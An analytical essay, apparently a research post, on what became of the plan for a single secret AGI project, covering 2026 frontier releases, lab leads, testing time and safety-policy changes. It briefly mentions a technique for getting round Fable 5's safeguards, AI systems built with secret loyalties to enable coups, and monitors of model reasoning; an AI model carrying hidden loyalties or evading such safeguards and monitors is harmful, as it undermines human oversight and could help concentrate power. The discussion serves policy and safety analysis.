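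Counting from the announcement leaves out the "several weeks" when Anthropic and some of its partners were already using the model. If that means three to six weeks, they had it for about six to nine weeks before AISI's GPT-5.5 results. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before launching it, so the real gap between the two companies could have been longer or shorter than either count.

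### Fable 5 and the export controls

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the 9 June release of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Anthropic later said that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. The statement of 2 June may therefore have meant only that this work was unfinished. Even so, outsiders had very little time between the statement and the launch to consider whether the release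 was wise.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could yet make a model that resisted every such technique, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish its evidence.

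The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The word has a different meaning in AI safety.

The episode counts against an assumption in Yudkowsky's version of the single-project plan, that the operators of the first AGI would hold a veto over everything people did with the technology. In June 2026, a letter was enough to end access to the leading model for its developer's own foreign staff. Paul Christiano had expected something like this in 2014, when he argued that a government would confiscate a dominant firm's assets rather than lose a fight with it. A project powerful enough for a pivotal act might be harder to stop, but it would first have to get through a period when it was less powerful.

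Access restrictions can also encourage other people to build their own systems. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* argued that the government and Anthropic had both shown that they could cut other people off from frontier models, and that this was pushing businesses and countries to look for AI that "no one else can terminate". Critch had warned of a similar reaction to a project that planned to shut its rivals down by force. If *The Batch* is right, restricting access, a much milder step, was enough to provoke one, though the newsletter described the trend without measuring it.

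### Models that only their developer uses

Developers also have models they have not offered to any customer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which means it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the papers had proofs that a computer could check.

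OpenAI could publish the mathematical results without releasing the model, because a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had a very capable system, but they could not test how it behaved or what else it could do. They also did not know when it had finished training, so they could not calculate how long OpenAI had been ahead.

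OpenAI kept both GPT-3 and GPT-4 to itself for months before releasing them, but a developer can now do more with an unreleased model. In 2020 such a model could write passable prose, while one that can solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics might also help its developer design the next model. Yudkowsky thought this kind of reinvestment would let a closed project outgrow an open economy. The October papers do not show whether OpenAI used the model for this.

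### Compared with the single-project plan

Neither case gave its developer the sole copy of a decisive technology. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview, but by June it had let about 200 organisations use the model, including Google, a competitor and launch partner. OpenAI's mathematics model fits the plan better, since as far as outsiders know only the company could use it. But the plan also required that no one else have an equivalent system, and several developers were by then releasing models at or near the frontier.

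The plan depended on keeping the project's capabilities secret, but Anthropic did nearly the opposite. *The Deferral Trap* points out that the company published a 244-page account of a model it had no intention of releasing to the public. OpenAI revealed its mathematics model by publishing what the model had written.

Publicity of this kind can speed up competitors, as it probably did after GPT-3. But the announcement of Mythos Preview cannot explain GPT-5.5, which followed three weeks later. That is too little time to train such a model, so OpenAI was already close. Later models may have benefited from the announcement, but nobody has estimated by how much.

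Anthropic's lead was between a few weeks and a few months, depending on the test, which was far too short for the year of safety work that Yudkowsky wanted. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but this was a forecast for the whole field, not for its nearest rival.

The purpose was also different. Fixing software does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and other developers kept working on their own models throughout. Project Glasswing is closer to Critch's "pivotal process", which included making the internet much more secure. Anthropic wrote that no single organisation could solve the problem, and it hoped that an independent body might eventually take over the larger projects. It also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The phrase is close to Bostrom's "decisive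 strategic advantage", but Anthropic meant a lead held by a group of countries with several competing developers.

OpenAI's mathematics results were not pivotal either. By Arbital's reasoning, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be.

By October, restricted access had become an ordinary part of Anthropic's business. The company opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply for the tier that suited their work, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

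### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argued against a real return to secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected that the first company to train AGI would by default keep it secret for some months, and meanwhile use it to automate its own research and build even more powerful systems.

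Only a few dozen people would then have to work out whether those systems could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thought this was likely to end in catastrophe, because the people making the judgements would have strong reasons to continue, and the many outside experts who might have noticed a mistake would not know there was anything to look at. If the systems did turn out to be controllable, the same small group would control them and could use them to take power. Everyone else would be exposed to both risks without being told about them.

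Kokotajlo had previously held the opposite view, that openness would produce an intense race won by somebody who cut corners on safety or grabbed power. His change of mind is notable because the risk of such a race was one of the main reasons for wanting a secret project. Wei Dai had raised the same worry about small teams, but he was criticising a plan that a nonprofit hoped to carry out someday, while Kokotajlo was describing what he expected existing companies to do within a few years.

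The best reply to Kokotajlo is that developers can restrict access for a good reason and for a limited time. AISI was not answering him, but it describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed systems can act before everyone has the same capabilities without the safeguards. Project Glasswing's partners had several months to look for flaws before anyone could download a comparable model.

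This is a good defence of Project Glasswing, but it doesn't answer most of Kokotajlo's argument. Kokotajlo mainly objects to hiding the capability itself, whereas Anthropic restricted who could use the model but told the public what it could do and let a government institute test it. The reply also depends on the work done during restricted access having a lasting benefit. That is true in software security once a flaw has been fixed and users have installed the fix, but it may not be true elsewhere. A few months of private access to a badly aligned AGI would be useful only if the people inside knew how to align it, and Kokotajlo thinks they would need outside help.

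Hiding a model would gain its developer very little time when a competitor can offer the public a similar one 23 days after the announcement, and the developer would still lose outside scrutiny. Publicity brings outside help, but it could also make competitors hurry and the race more dangerous. That was a serious argument for secrecy when one developer might have been two years ahead.

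## What became of the single-project plan, 2020–2026

MIRI lost faith in its main research programme in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. By 2024 it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and it was campaigning for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Some other people kept parts of the single-project plan but gave the leading role to a national government. Others looked for ways to gain time without relying on one developer's lead.

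### MIRI's undisclosed research

In 2017, the year of Yudkowsky's memo on secret projects, MIRI began a new research programme to find a way of building AI that people could understand and align from the start. This was meant as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in many small steps. If the new method had worked, a careful project could have used it to build the "minimal aligned AGI" in MIRI's plan.

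In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless the staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by giving each number an upper and a lower bound. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. But probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble.

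Some researchers had been avoiding whole areas of research because an idea might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room. Soares expected secrecy to speed up the work significantly overall, although MIRI would find it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get criticism from outsiders.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times as much as in 2017, though some of this paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

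Soares was unsure whether the staff had done the research badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders could hardly help him decide, since they had not seen most of the work. Publishing the work might not have saved the programme, but it would have let other researchers learn which ideas had failed.

### From research to an international halt

After several years of looking for a better plan, MIRI announced in early 2024 that public communication and policy were now its top priority. It said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

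MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI advances while letting people keep today's safe applications (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI also wants an "off-switch" that would give governments the legal and technical means to shut AI development down later, even if they are not willing to do so now (Harlan, *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, 2024).

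A lasting halt would be a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's definition. It could be done without an aligned AGI but would need governments to cooperate, which he had ruled out in *AGI Ruin*. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a halt could last only if it covered hardware and research as well as the largest training runs, in every country that might build AGI.

MIRI gave up on its research in December 2020, citing the difficulty of alignment, its own slow progress and the possibility that AGI was near. The spread of AI capabilities had little to do with this first change of course. At the time, DeepMind had only just trained a model comparable to GPT-3 and had not yet announced it. Even a project with a perfect monopoly would have had no safe system to use its lead for.

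Public release mattered more in 2023. Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected and concluded that even less time was left. But politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, which persuaded it that a campaign for a halt was worth trying. The failure to solve alignment therefore did more to end the single-project plan than the spread of capability did, while ChatGPT helped make its replacement, a halt, look possible. If alignment research had succeeded, the growing number of competitors would probably have become the main obstacle.

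### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the plan was not a reasonable bet even at the start. He says people had good enough reasons to see that a small team should not race to build a friendly AI, even without knowing how hard alignment would be. He mainly criticises the Sovereign that MIRI still hoped for in about 2013, but he thinks most of his objections also apply to a task-directed AGI.

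Dai gives five reasons:

- The team would be relying on its own answers to controversial questions in ethics. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), he had already argued from the record of past attempts at philosophical problems that a team was very unlikely to get a wide range of them right.
- The team could easily miss hidden safety problems.
- If the plan worked, a small group would gain power over the whole world.
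- Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it.
- The plan inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

Even if alignment is easy and the team's AI is safe, a few people working quickly and in secret can't be confident that they haven't overlooked a safety problem. Switching the system on would therefore be reckless, even if everything turned out well, but being cautious enough to leave it off would make the project pointless.

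One commenter answered that a team with a real solution should go ahead once it had checked everything several times and found a fair way to govern the result. Dai replied that cryptographers have published proofs that a system is secure, invited their whole field to look for mistakes, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. The commenter thought this argument was too strong, because careful experts do manage to build systems that are probably secure. Dai would have been more comfortable if thousands of researchers had examined the AI over years or decades, but a plan based on speed and secrecy did not allow that.

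Another commenter, partly playing devil's advocate, complained that Dai had not compared the plan with an alternative. The commenter said the plan's supporters already knew it was very bad but thought every other plan was worse. The commenter also expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and thought even a large international laboratory would improvise its ethics, overlook hidden problems and leave a few people in a position to seize power.

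Dai had instead proposed delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who could work on alignment. The commenter expected the extra geniuses to speed up dangerous AI too, since most of today's geniuses don't work on safety.

On the fifth point, the commenter distinguished MIRI's attempt to build an AI from Yudkowsky's efforts to get people thinking about AI. A talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 introduced Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, to the idea of AGI, and he also introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. He could have done both without planning to build anything. The commenter guessed that DeepMind's founders had never seen MIRI as a serious competitor.

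This is a good answer to the claim that the plan itself started a race. The claim that every project would have the same faults is less convincing for hidden safety problems, because a project that lets outsiders examine its work is more likely to find them. Dai considers it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short of working. He thinks that if they had nearly worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world.

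### A single government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, revived the argument for a lead, this time for the United States. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. If the United States were a year or two ahead of China at that point, he argued, it could spend some of that time on alignment and still finish first, but with a lead of only a month or two it would have to rush through the most dangerous stage. He therefore wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets much better against Chinese spies.

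Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that the United States should not race at all, arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Harlan reports that Bensinger wanted the country to lead an international alliance to halt the technology. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take, since an extra year would help a great deal if researchers need one year but very little if they need thirty.

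In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It recommended long-term contracts for leading AI companies, so it was not necessarily asking the government to merge them.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what a fully centralised American project would need, without recommending one. She suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take control of the necessary computing power. This could amount to a ban on large training runs elsewhere in the country, though experts dispute how far the act would allow it.

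Most of her proposals are meant to ensure that the project can stop. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the developers would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. The team estimating the chance of a catastrophe would be separate from the team responsible for preventing one.

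Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, each time training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

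Yudkowsky's memo let technical leaders prepare to erase the disks if the board made a terrible decision. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board the final say but protects employees who report dangers or formally dissent. The second approach is a better check on the people running the project, provided the board can resist politicians who are determined to win.

Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks that a plan to reach AGI first is incomplete without a plan for what to do next. The project would have to use its advantage without violence, leave its adversaries' sovereignty intact and avoid provoking an attack. She acknowledges that this may be impossible, in which case she would prioritize diplomacy.

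### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined the choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effect on racing unclear, because a merger would end competition among American companies but an official American project might make China race harder. They were also unsure about security, because a single project is easier to guard but might attract larger attacks.

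Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows how much China's reaction could matter. If four American companies and one Chinese company know each other's capabilities and are moderately hostile (enmity 0.5, µ = 2), the model gives a 45 per cent chance of disaster. Merging the American companies leaves two teams and cuts the risk to 23 per cent, if nothing else changes. But if the merger makes the two sides bitter enemies (enmity 1), the risk is still 42 per cent. The model leaves out any lead the American project would gain by pooling its chips and researchers.

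Hadshar and Davidson preferred several projects mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. Competing projects can keep each other in check, while the leaders of a single project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI. They thought improving the projects would be better than combining them.

A later Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), explains how such leaders could seize power. In the past, people planning a coup needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems do their work, a leader might need almost no human help. A head of state could have systems built to obey only him, or a company's chief executive could build a secret loyalty to himself into systems sold to the army. A small group could also keep the systems best at strategy and hacking for itself.

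Forethought's recommendations include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones. The second conflicts with Yudkowsky's idea of closure, because each additional person with access could cause a leak, though that person might also notice if the operators are planning a coup.

OpenAI's founders worried about this kind of domination in 2015, and the company's *Built for broad benefit* still opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. Selling access to AI gives many people some of its benefits but does much less to prevent a coup by insiders, who would still control the weights and any stronger unreleased model.

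### Deterrence between states

A national project would also need a way to deal with attacks by other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state will try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

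If the United States and China each expect the other to block any rush to build superintelligence, neither has much to gain from trying, and both have a reason to negotiate. This could gain time for safety even if no one has a lead. Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want to restrict the spread of chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

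An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a country can usually see missiles launched at it, but may not notice that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself. Better algorithms can produce a large advance inside a data centre that looks the same as before. A state might therefore act too late, or start a war over an ordinary training run. Secrecy makes both mistakes more likely, whereas in Yudkowsky's plan it protects the leader.

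### Limits agreed among laboratories

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common standard.

To calculate log-perplexity, L, a developer tests the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that came next. L is the average of −ln p, so a perfect predictor would score 0. The model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) is e^(−L), so lower scores mean better predictions. The probabilities below are calculated from Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models, as given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

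| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
| Model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing questions |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Nobody could have predicted the abilities in the last column from the scores, and Pachocki thinks OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on further limits in the same way. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

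Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea of limiting superintelligence on 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if its intelligence exceeded theirs by too much, and that the limits should therefore rise only as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as wanting many companies to succeed, instead of a race with a "sole winner".

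OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and said the pause had hurt it competitively. A laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether its competitors are doing the same. MIRI's plan relied on a lead long enough to make competitors' choices irrelevant. If everyone stops at the same agreed limit, nobody needs a lead.

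Perplexity may be a poor way to define that point. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a developer divides words into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief similarly objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

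Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Limits based on perplexity might even encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make a model at the limit more capable without improving its perplexity score.

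Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that laboratories kept to the limits or what would happen to one that broke them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court.

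Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a law instead, and published his proposal a few hours before OpenAI's. According to Diario TI, the proposal would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. It would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Raschka's December figures put Moonshot's best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier. If the American companies stopped at a limit for much longer than that, Moonshot could catch up and continue past it, unless it joined the agreement or the Chinese government held it back. Each country would then need a way to check what the other was training. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to start developing such checks early, possibly by building them into AI chips.

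## How much safety margin was lost

In 2017 Yudkowsky wanted a careful AGI project to be two years ahead of everyone else, or at least one year. Nobody has shown that any developer in 2026 was even six months ahead of its nearest rival. OpenAI has cut the time it allows for testing some models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their safety policies to account for competitors who take fewer precautions. Some of this would have happened without public release, and some of the lost margin may never have been available.

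### The lead in months

A leader can wait only until its nearest rival catches up, so the single-project plan depends on the gap between closed laboratories. Cottier estimates that OpenAI was the only developer with a model like GPT-3 for about 14 months from late 2019. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three to four months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and by July OpenAI had moved ahead on AISI's simulated network. A control method that took six months to finish, as in Bostrom's example, would not be ready before a lead of that size ran out.

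By December it was hard to say which developer was leading. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but he still did most of his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 because Astra had become less useful in many ways.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. By early November, the oldest had been finished for at least three months. If OpenAI had nothing similar, Anthropic's lead was longer than the public comparisons suggest. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model, the one behind its October mathematics papers, and outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's. The evidence for a closed gap of three or four months is therefore only moderate and comes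 mostly from hacking tests.

The evidence on open weights is better, because several groups have measured in different ways how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most of their recent figures fall between three and seven months. In 2022 the gap was 23 months, counted from the GPT-3 paper. Even a company with no lead over its closest rival could have several months before strangers can run a similar model without safeguards.

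### The lead in capability

A month's lead matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model should complete half the time, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Mozilla used the same kind of measure to compare open and closed models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks.

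A lead in months divided by 3.6 gives the number of doublings. The last column below shows how long a task the follower could manage when the leader can manage one of 27 hours.

| Lead | Doublings | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.7 | 16 minutes |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 2.7 hours |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 12.5 hours |

With the lead Yudkowsky wanted, the project's system could have succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 27 hours, or more than three working days, while its rivals' systems struggled with tasks longer than 15 minutes. With a four-month lead, a rival's system can handle tasks nearly half as long as the leader's can.

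The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and about 197 days for its whole data set. At the 197-day rate, a one-year lead equals 1.9 doublings, about the same as a seven-month lead today at the rate measured in November. The loss therefore looks smaller when measured in capability than in calendar time.

How reassuring that is depends on what the leader wants to do with its lead. A pivotal act requires a system much stronger than its rivals' systems, so doublings are the better measure. Safety work takes people's time, so a seven-month lead is equally useful for it however many doublings those months contain.

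AI could make up some of the difference by doing safety research itself, but it seems to be worse at this than at programming. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems where a computer checks the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to train one to decide what to investigate next, which a safety team has to do all the time.

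METR's horizon may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded unaided in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. At those rates, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The success rate also varied widely with the type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

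Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Growth was faster at lower success rates. The agents succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so at that level of reliability the length of task they could manage at least doubled in seven months. The conversion uses only the rate of growth, so the gap between two hours and 27 does not affect it. Slower growth at high reliability would undermine it, because a developer planning something irreversible needs a system that works nearly every time.

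A doubling also doesn't represent a fixed increase in danger. A model with twice the horizon may be only slightly better at hacking, or it may be the first that can complete an attack. Readers can use the table to compare leads, but not to tell whether any of them would have been enough.

### Testing time

OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it launched GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers of newer models only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the finding that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one current tester as saying "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes the drop from months to days.

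A few days later the company published its reasons for testing differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, explains that advances in reasoning let the company produce better models with less new training, so it releases them more often. The company therefore wanted automated tests for every important model, each with a preset score that would show the model might have become dangerous. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, would review the results and could ask for a "deep dive", for example by outside experts or in a biology laboratory.

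Part of the change came about because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and because many of the later models were smaller steps than GPT-4 had been. But some tests are slow however many computers a company has. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it explained its own change of policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

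Faster development reduces the safety margin further. In November 2026, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on the company's own index of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, models improve as much during a three-month test as they used to in nearly six months. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, there is less time to check that each new model is safe before it starts helping.

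The Financial Times story is reasonably good evidence about OpenAI. The six-month figure for GPT-4 appears in the company's own documents, and although the later figure comes from unnamed people, OpenAI responded by defending faster tests. The story is not evidence about other companies, and the length of a test doesn't measure the work that goes into it. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards within weeks. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. More people can run more tests at once, but they cannot find out in a week how a model behaves after three months of use.

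### The freedom to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied levels of safeguards to what a model could do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which refers to having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

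On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on all developers. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, they "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now lists the measures it will take by itself separately from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

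Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, and governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A secret project with a two-year lead would have faced the same problem, because Yudkowsky wanted it to keep its code safe from major governments.

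Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has not contained the risk but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that the leader will take the largest risks.

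The promise could soon matter. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the same reasoning about competitors but changes the definition of a highly capable model. One way a model can qualify is if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computing and another factor of three from better algorithms, or nine in all. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of about 81 (nine times nine).

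METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to this line. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In August, Anthropic had said its models had not yet crossed the line. If they do, the February wording would require Anthropic to delay only if it had clear evidence about its competitors' models, which may be secret.

OpenAI's change came earlier and was narrower. Its 2025 framework says that if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for the same type of danger. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. It set conditions:

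- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system.
- It must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce publicly that it is doing so.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

If every developer followed this rule, none could use it to become the least careful. But a single developer that ignored it could lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. If one company's safeguards stopped half of all attempts to get help with a weapon and OpenAI's stopped 99 per cent, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 51 per cent. The main protection is therefore OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk would not rise much.

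The clause also covers the abilities that OpenAI calls "Critical". These include speeding up AI research so much that, for several months, each new generation of models takes about four weeks to develop, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI promises to stop developing a system with such abilities until it has worked out adequate safeguards. On a plain reading, the clause could let OpenAI lower its standard for adequate safeguards in response to a rival's release.

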